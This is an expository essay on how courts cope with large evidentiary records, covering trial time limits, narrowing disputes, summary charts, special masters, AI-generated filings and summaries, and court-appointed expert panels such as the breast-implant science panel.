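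In 1979 Judge John Grady was about to try an antitrust suit that MCI, a young long-distance telephone company, had brought against AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network. AT&T kept telling him that the trial would take 18 months. In *MCI Communications Corp. v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co.*, Grady (1979) wrote that he looked forward to it with "restrained enthusiasm". He had 400 civil cases on his calendar, and with about 30 more arriving each month, some 540 would come in during an 18-month trial.

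Grady told each party to list its witnesses, summarise what they would say and estimate the time again. MCI listed 17 witnesses and asked for 26 days. AT&T listed more than 180, many of whom would have repeated one another, according to Quimbee's *MCI Communications Corp. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Co*, a summary for law students. Grady gave each side 26 days. AT&T lost and challenged the limit on appeal, but the Seventh Circuit upheld it in 1983. The limit was hard to call arbitrary because Grady had examined the proposed testimony before setting it. The appeals court added that a judge should be ready to relax such a limit if it proves too tight. A year later, in an injury case against Honda, the same court criticised rigid hour limits for making everyone watch the clock.

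English judges can also control the length of a trial, but they have not always done so. In *Three Rivers v. Bank of England*, the liquidators of BCCI, a bank that collapsed in 1991, accused the Bank of England of misconduct in supervising it. Their barrister's opening speech took about 80 days, and the Bank's barrister then spoke for 119, more than four times as long as Grady allowed MCI for its whole case. The liquidators abandoned the claim in November 2005, nearly two years after the trial began.

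Judges who set time limits tend to like the results. In the Kentucky District Court's *United States v. Reaves* (1986), a criminal case, the judge gave the prosecution ten days and set proportionate limits for the other stages of the trial. He thought the prosecution's case was still too long, but he noticed that the prosecutors "quickly reached the point with each witness" as their time ran out. Some limits are much tighter. ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, describes a judge who ignored the parties' estimate of three weeks and gave them four days, with a timer and 20 minutes for each opening statement.

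Engstrom (2018), however, doubts in *The Trouble with Trial Time Limits* that the limits are fair or even very useful, although courts and commentators have praised them for saving money and helping jurors follow the evidence. Civil trials in the United States are rarer than ever, yet judges seem to be imposing time limits on them more often than ever. The judge in *Reaves* could see that the prosecutors had sped up, but he was less able to see what they had left out.

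### Agreeing on what is in dispute

Parties can fit more into a limited trial if they stop proving facts that neither side seriously doubts. A judge can order each side to list the facts it intends to prove, with the evidence for each, and order the other side to admit or deny them one by one. English courts often have opposing experts do something similar in a joint statement.

Summary judgment has a small version of this procedure. The District Court in Utah explained in 2024 that a party asking for summary judgment there must file a concise statement of undisputed facts and cite evidence in an appendix for each. The opponent has good reason to answer carefully, because Rule 56(e) lets the judge treat a fact as undisputed if the opponent fails to address it properly. The judge can then concentrate on the few paragraphs where the sides cite different evidence.

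Judge Harold Greene tried this on a much larger scale in *United States v. AT&T*, the government's own suit to break up the telephone company. The Justice Department filed it in 1974, and Greene took it over in 1978. He made the parties exchange increasingly detailed statements of what they would prove and how, then told them to negotiate a set of agreed facts and set out what they still disputed. Several teams of lawyers from each side worked on this at once. They were still working in September 1980, so the trial could not start in October as planned.

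The AT&T trial began in January 1981, and within a year the parties had presented nearly all their evidence. They settled on 8 January 1982, and AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. Baxter dropped the IBM case the same day, after a six-year trial. The two cases differed in too many ways to credit narrowing alone for the shorter trial, and Greene was by all accounts a firmer manager than Edelstein. Negotiating the agreed facts also took the lawyers a great deal of time, but they did it before the trial, and the judge did not have to listen to the negotiations.

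A party that benefits from delay can force the judge to read the evidence anyway, by denying nearly everything or by admitting facts only with heavy qualifications. Judges can penalise unreasonable denials, but first they have to work out which ones were unreasonable.

### Summaries

Some facts are spread across thousands of documents, so no pinpoint citation can prove them. Suppose a supplier says that a customer underpaid 40,000 invoices by a total of $3 million. Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the supplier prove the total with a chart or calculation if the invoices are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. But the supplier must make the originals available for the other side to examine or copy at a reasonable time and place, and the judge may also order the supplier to bring them to court.

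An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2024 made clear that such a summary is itself evidence, whether or not the originals are also in evidence. Some judges had been telling juries that these summaries were not evidence. A new Rule 107, in effect from the same day, covers illustrative aids, such as a lawyer's slides or a timeline that highlights events that help one side. A judge may allow an aid that helps the jury understand the evidence or the argument, unless dangers such as confusion or unfair prejudice substantially outweigh that help. An aid is not evidence, and jurors cannot take it into their deliberations unless all the parties consent or the judge finds good cause.

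The two rules are worth keeping separate because, after weeks of testimony, jurors may remember a good chart better than the evidence behind it. Two honest accountants should get the same total from the same invoices, but they would draw different timelines of a cover-up.

A party can still slant a total by choosing which invoices to include, but the opponent can catch this by using its right to inspect the originals. This right is less useful to an opponent who cannot pay anyone to look, or who received the invoices in a document dump. Still, checking a few hundred of the 40,000 invoices will often reveal a serious error if there is one, and it costs much less than preparing a rival summary.

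### How much can a judge learn from one check?

All these rules assume that a judge can decide well after seeing a small part of the evidence, even when an interested party has chosen that part. The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied simple models in which we can work out exactly how well such a judge can decide.

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) consider a speaker who wants a listener to say yes, and a listener who can check only one of two relevant facts. In one of their examples, a job applicant has had two previous jobs. Suppose the applicant's performance in each job is a number between 0 and 1, with every combination equally likely. The employer wants to hire anyone whose two numbers add up to at least 1, but has time to call only one former employer. The applicant knows both numbers and wants the job whatever they are.

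An employer who ignores the applicant can't do better than calling about the first job every time and hiring if the number is at least 1/2. This is wrong in a quarter of cases. Half the mistakes are hiring applicants who did well in the first job but too badly in the second, and the other half are rejecting applicants who did badly in the first but well enough in the second to make up for it.

Now suppose the employer lets the applicant choose which job to check, but raises the bar to 2/3. There are three groups of mistakes:

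- The first job reaches 2/3, but the second was so bad that the total is below 1. This covers 1/18 of all cases.
- The second job reaches 2/3, but the total is below 1 because of the first. This covers another 1/18.
- Neither job reaches 2/3, but the total is at least 1, as with 0.6 and 0.6. This also covers 1/18.

Wrong hires and wrong rejections together make up 1/6 of cases, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better. The employer still makes only one call, but makes a third fewer mistakes because the applicant's choice carries information. The employer has to set a higher bar because the applicant will offer the better job. By the same reasoning, a judge who reads only the pages a party has cited should expect those pages to favor that party.

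A judge sometimes does better by choosing at random which evidence to check. Suppose a lawyer says that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one. If each witness could have given any of ten accounts, there are 100 possible combinations. The best rule that doesn't use chance gets nine of them wrong. Instead, the judge can make the lawyer commit to what both witnesses said and then pick one witness at random to check. If the witnesses in fact agree, the lawyer has to misreport one of them, and the judge has an even chance of picking that one. The expected number of mistakes falls to five.

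An earlier paper, *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), adds an opponent. There are five equally important points, each of which favours one debater or the other, so there are 32 possible situations. The listener wants to side with the debater favoured by at least three of them. Both debaters know all five points and cannot misstate them, but the listener has time to hear only two.

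If one side speaks alone and wins by showing any two points in its favour, the listener is wrong in 10 of the 32 situations. Requiring both points to come from the first three or both from the last two reduces this to four. A speaker with three good points always has two in one of those groups, so the listener is wrong only when the speaker has exactly two good points and both are in the same group. If the sides take turns and make one point each, the listener is wrong in three situations under the best rule.

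Taking turns helps because the listener can learn from a reply that doesn't answer the point just raised. Under the best rule, if the first debater raises point 3, the other can win only by answering with point 4. An answer about point 1 may be true and just as important, but the listener infers from it that point 4 favours the first debater. Similarly, when a witness answers a different question from the one asked, lawyers infer that a direct answer would have been unfavourable.

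The gain from adding an opponent is small, however, and the rule that produces it is an odd list of which points answer which. Glazer and Rubinstein think real rules have to be simple enough to state in ordinary language. They consider one in which a reply must come from the same natural group as the point it answers, such as one Far Eastern city in answer to another. That rule leads to seven mistakes, which is worse than hearing one side under a good rule.

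In the same model, a different procedure makes no mistakes. One side names three points that it says favour it, and the other wins if it can show that one of them does not. A side that has three such points can name them safely, while a side with only two must include a false one. The listener never has to check more than one point. A statement of undisputed facts at summary judgment works similarly, since the opponent can attack whichever paragraph is weakest. But the opponent in the model knows every point and can conclusively refute a false one. A real opponent may not have found the document that refutes it, or the document may be ambiguous.

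### Do limits favour simple falsehoods?

In these models every point takes equally long to make, which is often untrue in court. The maker of the faulty pump can say in one sentence that the pump passed its safety tests. The hospital may need an hour to explain that the tests used a different valve, that the failures came at a pressure nobody tested, and that an engineer had noticed. If both sides get equal time, the maker has an advantage unrelated to who is right. The advantage grows if the hospital also has the burden of proof.

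This is a serious objection to tight limits, but removing them does not solve the problem. The jury's attention is limited whatever the judge does, and with no cap the maker could answer the hospital's hour with three weeks of repetitive testimony. A cap at least lets the hospital choose which parts of its explanation to drop. The other devices also save time. If the maker has to admit which valve it tested, the hospital can use its hour for the rest, and a Rule 1006 chart can present years of pump failures in a few minutes. A judge can also give more time to the side with the harder explanation. The objection is strongest when the judge sets the limit before learning what either side needs to explain, which Grady avoided by asking for the witness lists first.

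Evidence on length and success comes mainly from appeals. *Too Many Notes?* (2015), by Gregory Sisk and Michael Heise, studied civil appeals in the Ninth Circuit and found that appellants who filed longer briefs won more often, although lawyers usually advise each other to be brief. The reason may be that appeals with a real chance of success are more complicated and need more explaining, and Sisk and Heise did not conclude that padding works. They warned that a lower word limit could hurt appellants more than their opponents. In December 2016 the limit for a main brief fell from 14,000 words to 13,000. Huang found that busy courts reverse less often, so an appellant with a complicated case may be hurt by both the lower limit and the court's caseload.

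### Long filings written with AI

Before AI systems could write legal documents, the time needed for drafting limited the length of filings even where no rule did. AI has removed most of that time. But the best-known court responses of 2025 mainly addressed invented citations, which also appear in short filings.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, lawyers used AI to help prepare a ten-page brief for Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge handling part of the dispute for the court. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner discovered the problem because he found the authorities interesting enough to look up. He ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000. Two months later Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, disqualified three lawyers from a prison case over invented citations. The High Court in London warned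 lawyers in June 2025 that citing fake cases could lead to contempt proceedings.

Courts already have ways to deal with overlong filings. In September 2025 Judge Steven Merryday struck out an 85-page complaint by President Trump against the New York Times and allowed him to file a new one of no more than 40 pages. The case did not involve AI, but a judge could treat a machine-written complaint the same way.

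Page limits are less useful against a party that files many documents of permitted length. With almost no effort, that party can use AI to fill each one with precise-looking citations, and the opponent has to look up every citation. Some judges now use AI themselves to summarise what they receive. In the worst cases, US courts can turn to an older remedy and order a person who keeps abusing the process to get a judge's permission before filing anything new.

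## What happens when a court hands the reading to someone else?

When a record is still too long for a judge to read after the parties have narrowed it, the judge can appoint someone else to read the evidence and report back. US federal courts call this person a special master. Whitehair (2016) explains in *Research on Fed. R. Civ. P. 53 from subcommittee member Greg Whitehair* that these courts took the practice from the English Court of Chancery, and that the federal rules have provided for it since 1938.

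### What Rule 53 allows

Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can give a master any work that the parties agree to. Without their agreement, a master can handle matters before or after trial only if no available judge can deal with them effectively and in good time. At trial, a master can hear evidence and recommend findings of fact only on issues that a jury will not decide, and only if the appointment is justified by an exceptional condition, an accounting, or a difficult calculation of damages.

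The order appointing the master must state the master's duties and pay, any limits on the master's authority, when the master may talk privately to the judge or to one side, and how the judge will review the findings. The master can then run the proceedings and impose some penalties. The parties usually pay the master, though the money can also come from a fund the court controls, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Masters—United States*.

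Take the supplier who says that a customer underpaid 40,000 invoices. If the two sides disagree about what thousands of the invoices mean, a summary chart will not settle the dispute. The judge could appoint an accountant as master to go through the invoices with both sides' bookkeepers and file a report. Each side would normally have 21 days to object. If the customer objected to the findings on 300 invoices, the judge would have to decide those 300 afresh, without deferring to the master, which lawyers call de novo review. The judge could adopt the rest of the report. The parties can agree instead that the judge will correct only clear errors.

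The objections therefore tell the judge which part of the record to read, much as pinpoint citations do at summary judgment.

### Two judges who handed over too much

In 1955 Walter La Buy, a federal judge in Chicago, had two antitrust suits waiting for trial. The owners of 87 shoe repair shops had brought one, and six wholesalers had brought the other. Both groups accused manufacturers and retailers of fixing the price of shoe repair supplies. When the shop owners' lawyers estimated that their trial would take six weeks, La Buy said he did not know when he could hear it. He asked whether the parties would accept a master, and they ignored the question. The next day he sent both cases to a master, a practising lawyer who was to report on everything, including whether there had been a conspiracy.

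All the parties objected, and an appeals court ordered La Buy to take the cases back. The Supreme Court upheld that order in *La Buy v. Howes Leather Co* (1957). La Buy had cited his crowded calendar, but most busy judges could say the same, and if that were enough, referring cases to masters would become the rule. He had also cited the cases' complexity, which the Court considered "an impelling reason for trial before a regular, experienced trial judge". La Buy had spent years ruling on motions in these cases and could probably have finished them faster than anyone else. The Court called the referral "little less than an abdication of the judicial function". It would have let a master calculate each plaintiff's losses, but only after a judge had found the defendants liable. Four justices dissented because they thought the appeals court should have waited until the cases were over.

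Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson gave a master a similarly broad job in December 1997. The Justice Department said that Microsoft had broken an earlier settlement by making computer manufacturers take its web browser with Windows 95. Jackson appointed Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard professor, to hear the evidence and propose findings on all the issues in the case. The Justice Department defended the choice, arguing that the matter was urgent and that Lessig understood the law and the technology.

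The D.C. Circuit (1998), the federal appeals court in Washington, withdrew the reference. It saw nothing exceptional about the case, which depended mainly on the meaning of the settlement, a document written in plain English. The government also made an argument that the *La Buy* opinion had not discussed, that Jackson would remain the real judge because he could review Lessig's findings afresh.

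The appeals court found no such promise in Jackson's order and thought he had no power to make one. Rule 53 then required a judge sitting without a jury to accept a master's findings of fact unless they were clearly erroneous. Jackson would therefore have had to accept any reasonable finding by Lessig, even one he would not have made himself. The court called Lessig a "surrogate judge". It suggested that if the technology became too difficult, Jackson could appoint an expert witness, whom both sides could cross-examine.

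Rule 53 changed in 2003 to make fresh review of contested findings the default. Under the new rule, Jackson could have promised the fresh review that the government wanted to rely on. That promise probably would not have saved the reference, because the appeals court also doubted that fresh review could make up for the lack of an exceptional reason, which Rule 53 still requires.

### Florida v. Georgia

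When one US state sues another, the case goes straight to the Supreme Court, so no trial court hears the witnesses first. The justices cannot easily hold a trial themselves, so they usually appoint a master. The justices treat Rule 53 as a guide but do not have to follow it.

In 2013 Florida asked the Court to limit how much water Georgia took from the Flint River. The Flint flows into a lake on the border between the states, and from there the Apalachicola River carries the water through Florida to a bay known for its oysters. The oyster population had collapsed in 2012, during a drought, and Florida blamed Georgia's farmers. The Army Corps of Engineers controls the dam between the lake and the Apalachicola, but the federal government refused to become a party.

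The Court appointed Ralph Lancaster, a lawyer from Maine. In 18 months of discovery, the states handed over 7.2 million pages, which would take one person 60 working years to read at a minute a page. Only part of this became evidence at the five-week trial. In February 2017, Lancaster sent the justices a 70-page report.

He recommended that Florida lose on the single ground that it had not shown, by clear and convincing evidence, that an order against Georgia would help. He was willing to assume that Georgia had used too much water and that Florida had suffered for it. But the Corps could cancel out any extra water from the Flint by holding back water elsewhere, and the order would not bind the Corps.

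In *Florida v. Georgia* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected this by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that Lancaster had set too strict a standard, because he had demanded near-certain proof that an order could deliver the extra water Florida needed before anyone had worked out how much that was.

Breyer also said that the justices had read the parts of the record that the parties, outside groups and Lancaster had cited, along with several others that looked relevant. A master's findings deserved "respect and a tacit presumption of correctness", but the justices were responsible for the final answer.

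The majority read in detail about how the dam operates. During what the Corps calls drought operations, it releases about 5,000 cubic feet of water a second regardless of inflow and stores any extra, so limiting Georgia's water use would give Florida almost no additional water on those days. But the majority noticed that fuller reservoirs would end drought operations sooner, and that the Corps would then let much or all of the extra water through. Breyer cited exhibits, which Lancaster had not addressed, suggesting that a limit might have avoided drought operations altogether in 2011 and 2012. The majority also looked up government measurements of the Apalachicola for the summer of 2016.

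The four dissenters relied on Georgia's expert, who had testified that in dry years a limit would make virtually no difference in the months when the river was lowest. All the justices had the same report and record, but they disagreed about how a dam worked. Fresh review gave the parties a second opinion that was not obviously more reliable than the first.

The Court sent the case back for more findings. Lancaster retired, and the justices replaced him with Paul Kelly, a federal judge. After further briefs and argument, Kelly wrote an 81-page report that again recommended against Florida, this time for several reasons, including that Georgia's water use had done Florida no serious harm.

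SCOTUSblog reported that Florida objected to Kelly starting from scratch. According to The George Washington Law Review's *Florida v. Georgia*, the state also contrasted Kelly's finding with Lancaster's remark that Florida had suffered "real harm". The two masters disagreed less than this contrast suggests, because Lancaster thought that low water had harmed Florida but had only assumed that Georgia was to blame.

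In *Florida v. Georgia* (2021), the Supreme Court reviewed the record itself and unanimously sided with Kelly. Justice Barrett, writing for the Court, drew much of her evidence from Florida's side. Florida had allowed record oyster harvests in 2011 and 2012. It had put clean shells, on which young oysters grow, on only 180 acres in ten years, although one exhibit recommended 200 acres a year. One of Florida's experts had modelled two of the main oyster beds and found that a limit on Georgia's water use would have increased the weight of oysters there by less than 1.5% in 2012. Florida said the effect would have been larger nearer the river, but its experts had not modelled those beds.

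Florida had the burden of proof, so Barrett needed to decide only whether its evidence showed that Georgia was a significant cause of the oysters' deaths. She did not claim to know why they died. The Court took eight years and used two special masters to resolve the question about Georgia, but by the end the justices could answer it by checking a fairly small number of exhibits and pages of testimony.

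### How often judges use masters

The most detailed figures on how often federal courts appoint special masters are old. Willging, Hooper and colleagues searched the court records of 445,729 federal cases that ended in 1997 and 1998 for *Special Masters' Incidence and Activity* (2000), a Federal Judicial Center study. They defined "special master" broadly, including some court-appointed experts. Judges or parties formally considered an appointment in about three of every thousand cases, and judges made one in fewer than two of every thousand. Even in patent, environmental and air-crash cases, judges or parties considered an appointment less than 3% of the time.

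The researchers then examined 64 appointments. About a third involved work before trial, such as resolving discovery disputes, and about a third involved the trial stage. Seventeen masters wrote findings of fact on selected issues, but only one did so on every issue in a case. Others ran settlements or monitored whether a party was obeying an order. Masters have also helped with sampling, as one did in the human rights suit against the estate of Ferdinand Marcos, the former president of the Philippines.

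Judges nearly always accepted the masters' reports. Of the 58 reports they formally acted on, they adopted the findings of fact in 25, modified them in three and rejected them in none. They rejected a master's recommendations twice. The master seemed to have a substantial or decisive influence on the outcome in about half of the appointments.

This could mean that the masters did careful work, or that the judges did not check it closely. Under the old rule, judges also had to accept findings that were not clearly wrong, so one would expect few rejections. The study cannot show whether judges have rejected more since 2003. Judges also did not formally review every report. Where the researchers could tell, judges had reviewed and acted on 24 of 38 initial reports.

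### Cost, delay, bias and rubber stamps

The parties pay nothing for a judge, but masters charge by the hour, typically $200 in the study. Among the twelve appointments for which the total bill could be found, the median was about $63,000, and a quarter cost $315,000 or more. The two sides usually split the cost equally, which is harder on a small hospital than on a large manufacturer. Rule 53 now requires judges to consider whether the expense is fair and to guard against unreasonable cost.

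A judge can often avoid the cost of a master by using a magistrate judge, whom the government already pays. Willging and colleagues interviewed masters about their work before or during trial. Half said a magistrate judge could have done all of it, and most of that half were magistrate judges themselves. The other half thought their cases needed technical knowledge. *Searching from Within*, an article about large groups of related lawsuits, concludes that district and magistrate judges now do most of the fact-finding themselves and rarely give masters broad powers.

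Masters can also slow a case down. In *La Buy* the Supreme Court quoted Arthur Vanderbilt, New Jersey's chief justice, who knew "no more effective way of putting a case to sleep" than sending it to a busy lawyer. About half of the lawyers in the 2000 study said that the master had ended the case sooner, while the others saw no gain or thought that the case had taken longer. One client had to settle because of a six-month delay. Still, almost all of the lawyers thought that the appointment had been worthwhile, including several whose clients had done badly out of it. Most of them had accepted the master in the first place, however, so they were already inclined to view the appointment favorably.

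Bias is harder to deal with, because one person's reading shapes everything the judge sees. Microsoft (1997) objected to Lessig partly because of things he had written, and argued that the parties should be able to examine a candidate's possible biases before the judge chose anyone. The appeals court withdrew the reference without deciding whether he was biased. Some lawyers in the study were uneasy when judges appointed their own former law clerks, since few lawyers want to tell a judge that a trusted former assistant is unsuitable. Rule 53 now holds masters to the same conflict-of-interest standards as judges unless the parties agree otherwise, and gives the parties a chance to be heard before the appointment. These requirements deal with financial and personal ties better than with strong opinions.

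The most serious worry is that fresh review becomes a formality, since a judge who had time to go through the evidence properly might not have needed a master. The best reply is that the judge has to re-examine only the findings that someone contests. This works when the losing side knows the record and can say what the master got wrong, as Florida and Georgia could. It works less well when neither side has noticed an important document. The Supreme Court also hears only a few dozen cases a year, so it can give a dispute over a river far more attention than a trial judge with hundreds of cases can give to 300 invoices.

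The legal profession seems fairly comfortable with this trade-off. The American Bar Association's *ABA Guidelines for the Appointment and Use of Special Masters* (2019) set out how courts should use masters. When the association adopted the guidelines, it also asked for a rule change to let bankruptcy courts appoint masters.

### When the reader is a program

An AI system can now summarize a long document for a judge in a minute or so, for almost nothing, which removes most of the cost and delay of using a master. But a judge who uses AI privately need not issue an appointing order or show the parties the summary, so they may have nothing to object to.

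In *Evans v. HMRC* (2025), Christopher McNall, a judge in the UK's tax tribunal, took the unusual step of disclosing that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the papers. He was deciding a procedural dispute in writing, without a hearing, and did not have to judge whether any witness was honest. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did not use AI for legal research.

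McNall therefore checked the output himself. The parties learned about the summaries from the decision, when it was too late to correct them. This risk is modest in a small case, because the judge can also read the papers. In a 26,000-page case, a judge could check every statement in a summary against its source and still miss what the summary left out.

In July 2025, two American judges retracted rulings after lawyers found errors in the published versions. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling in a shareholder lawsuit because it contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, replaced an order against a state law on diversity programmes. The original had named people who were not parties and relied on sworn statements that were not in the record. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Neals said an intern had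 used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out without their usual review.

Wingate's order is the more relevant of the two because it misstated the record as well as the law. The errors were easy for the lawyers to spot, since they knew who was in the case and who had testified. A summary that described a real witness's evidence a little too favourably would have been harder for them to spot.

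Official guidance leaves judges to check what AI produces. In the October 2025 version of its guidance, the judiciary in England and Wales lists summarising long texts as a potentially useful task for AI, but tells judges to make sure the summary is accurate and advises against using AI for legal research or analysis. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, from July 2025, allows AI but warns judges against delegating core judicial functions to it. It also tells them to verify AI output and consider whether to disclose that they used AI.

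The American Arbitration Association, a private body that runs arbitrations, goes further by letting AI draft the decision. It launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025, starting with construction disputes that the parties agree to resolve on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties can correct its account before it assesses the merits and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award.

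This is closer to Rule 53 than to what McNall did, because the parties see how the system has understood their case while they can still correct it. But they can correct only the summary, so they cannot object to the reasoning in the draft award the way Florida objected to Kelly's report. The human arbitrator has to catch any mistakes in the draft. US courts overturn arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and misreading a document is not normally one of them.

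## What does a court-appointed expert add?

A judge who has time to read all the evidence may still be unable to tell who is right. In *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging (1993) report one such case, described to them by a federal judge. The plaintiffs wanted to stop construction of a school for children with multiple handicaps because they believed the site lay on a seismic fault. Both sides called outstanding experts, who opposed each other so bitterly that, in the judge's view, they "had become advocates".

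The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs had not met their burden of proof. He thought this would be unfair, because the defendants had refused to allow testing that might have settled the matter, and he did not want to leave a question about children's safety unanswered. After the trial he reopened the case and appointed his own expert. The expert recommended tests, which ruled out the danger, and the judge let the construction go ahead.

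This judge needed someone who understood the subject well enough to say what further evidence would decide the dispute. A special master who condensed the record would still have left him to choose between the same two experts.

### Rule 706

US federal judges can appoint an expert witness under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The committee that drafted the rule worried about parties shopping for favorable experts and about experts who sold their opinions.

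A judge considering an appointment can ask the parties to give any reasons against it and to nominate candidates, but can also choose someone neither side proposed. The expert must agree to serve. The judge sets out the expert's duties in writing or at a conference that the parties can attend. The expert must tell both sides about any findings, and either side can take the expert's deposition. The judge or either side can call the expert to testify, and both sides can then cross-examine the expert, including the side that called the expert. The parties can still use their own experts.

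In most civil cases the parties pay for the expert, in whatever shares the judge sets, and the winner can usually recover its share from the loser. Public funds pay for the expert in criminal cases and in disputes over compensation for property the government has taken. The judge decides whether to tell a jury who chose the expert.

A court-appointed expert has a narrower job than a special master. If the hospital's engineer and the pump maker's engineer disagreed about what a pressure test proved, a court-appointed engineer could study the test and testify about it. The fact-finder would weigh that testimony with the rest of the evidence. A master could propose a finding that the pump was faulty.

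Judges can also appoint a technical adviser, who explains the subject to the judge but does not testify. They do this under the court's inherent power, which does not depend on a specific rule. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court for most of New England said that such appointments should be "hen's teeth rare". Because the adviser supplies no evidence, the parties can depose or cross-examine the adviser only if the judge allows it. Some courts have not let the parties help choose the adviser or see the adviser's report.

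### The breast-implant panel

In the 1990s, tens of thousands of women sued the makers of silicone-gel breast implants, claiming that the implants had caused lupus and other diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Judge Sam Pointer, in Alabama, managed the federal cases before trial, and more than 27,000 had reached him by October 1999. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) describes how he tried to get one reliable scientific answer for all the cases.

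In 1994 a manufacturer suggested a neutral panel of scientists, but Pointer thought it would cost too much and that the science was changing too quickly. In 1996 judges in New York and Oregon began looking for their own experts. The plaintiffs' lawyers then asked Pointer for a national panel, because they feared that the manufacturers' legal teams would overwhelm local lawyers in one court after another. The manufacturers objected. Pointer wondered whether they meant it or secretly wanted the panel, like Br'er Rabbit begging not to be thrown into the briar patch.

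Pointer appointed four scientists in August and September 1996: immunologist Betty Diamond, epidemiologist Barbara Hulka, toxicologist Nancy Kerkvliet and rheumatologist Peter Tugwell, a specialist in diseases of the joints and connective tissue. None had done research on breast implants, so they had no earlier findings to defend, but they also had a lot to learn. The six people who selected them had spent about half their time checking candidates for conflicts of interest.

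Pointer asked the panel whether existing research gave a reliable and reasonable basis for concluding that the implants caused or worsened these diseases. He also asked whether other qualified scientists could legitimately disagree with the panel's answer. The second question was useful because a judge who hears only the panel's opinion cannot tell whether a dissenting expert belongs to a respectable minority or has no scientific support.

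The panel began with thousands of documents in eleven large boxes, and the parties eventually submitted more than 35 feet of paper. Pointer had each side list forty priority articles for each scientist, and the parties also drew up an overall top 100. Most of the panel found the lists a great help, though one member complained that they followed the parties' arguments. The scientists also questioned the parties' experts at two conferences and searched the literature themselves. They rarely found anything the parties had not supplied at some point, which suggests that the parties had trouble ranking the studies, not finding them.

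Diamond covered the research on human immune systems, Kerkvliet covered the animal experiments, and Hulka and Tugwell dealt mainly with studies of patients. Two members had small teams that helped review studies and reanalyse the published data.

In November 1998 the panel reported finding no reliable scientific basis for the claim that the implants caused these diseases. Hulka found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases. Kerkvliet concluded that silicone had not made autoimmune disease more common or more severe in animals. Diamond thought many of the immune studies were poorly designed, often because they compared women with implants to unsuitable groups. Tugwell noted that many of the complaints were common among people without implants, and that some studies had not established when a symptom began. California Healthline's *SILICONE IMPLANTS* reported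 at the time that the panel had not ruled out that later research might find a link.

The scientists thought the report was their main task, and several were surprised to learn that lawyers would question them about it. In February 1999 each side had three hours to question each scientist, and Pointer made the scientists hand over personal notes, including notes in the margins of articles. In April they testified on videotape for eight days so courts across the country could use the recordings at trial.

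During the first round of questioning, the plaintiffs' lawyers discovered that Tugwell had been in contact with Bristol-Myers Squibb, one of the defendants. According to California Healthline's *BREAST IMPLANTS*, they alleged that he had taken a $750 honorarium for an arthritis seminar and agreed to take part in company research. The company replied that its dealings with him were minimal and concerned arthritis treatments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict*. Pointer refused to disqualify Tugwell or withdraw the report. He found Tugwell's work unbiased and thought his own instructions about such contacts had been unclear, but he let the plaintiffs cross-examine Tugwell at length about the contacts.

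The panel took about three years and cost roughly $940,000, most of which the federal courts paid. The parties also paid almost $1.2 million for lawyers to represent the scientists. By March 2001 nobody had finished editing the videotapes, which Pointer had expected to be the main product.

The written report had more effect. Pointer said cases kept settling at about the same rate, but claims for these diseases lost their value and the settlements became smaller. Other judges cited the report, usually alongside other evidence, when they excluded experts who blamed implants for disease. One federal judge did not let a jury hear the panel's findings, and the jury awarded the plaintiff $10 million. The judge later overturned the award for lack of reliable scientific evidence. Courts rarely get an outside check on whether an expert was right, but in this case independent scientific panels later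 studied related questions and reached conclusions consistent with those of Pointer's panel.

In *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation*, Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, calls such panels a formulaic solution that makes no allowance for the circumstances in which people produce scientific evidence. A panel that reviews published work does depend on which studies other people chose to do and fund. An expert can avoid this limit by proposing new tests, as the expert in the school case did, but Pointer told his panel not to do its own research.

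### The cheaper version in Oregon

Judge Robert Jones handled about 70 of the implant cases in Oregon. He appointed four technical advisers, who finished in about four months. They cost about $76,000, including the special master who had helped to find them. The special master was a medical professor and Jones's first cousin. Jones said the relationship caused no problems, and no lawyer complained to him about it.

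To decide whether the plaintiffs' experts could testify, Jones held a four-day hearing, with one day for each scientific field. The experts gave their views as a narrative and then faced cross-examination, while the advisers listened and asked questions. At the plaintiffs' request, Jones later added some of the protections in Rule 706, including written instructions and a chance to question the advisers about their reports. But the questioning took place only three days after the advisers submitted the reports, and nearly all the plaintiffs' lawyers and several defence lawyers thought it inadequate.

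Jones excluded the plaintiffs' evidence that implants caused disease, but he delayed the effect of his ruling until Pointer's panel had reported. The cases then settled. Some of the extra money and time in Alabama went into examining the scientists more thoroughly, but much of it went on lawyers and poor organisation. The panel members thought firmer deadlines would have let them finish in a year.

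### Why judges rarely appoint experts

Joe Cecil of the Federal Judicial Center said that when he and his colleagues began studying court-appointed experts in 1990, they found more articles calling for such experts than examples of their use, according to CancerNetwork. Cecil and Willging then wrote to all 537 active federal trial judges. Of the 431 who replied, 86 (20%) had appointed an expert under Rule 706, just over half of them only once. Cecil and Willging estimated that the judges had made about 225 appointments, far more than published rulings suggested.

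Of the judges who answered a question about court-appointed experts, 87% thought that such an expert could help in at least some cases. The researchers asked 81 judges why appointments were nevertheless so rare, and many gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty finding a neutral expert | 14 |
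| Difficulty getting the expert paid | 14 |
| Noticing the need too late | 13 |
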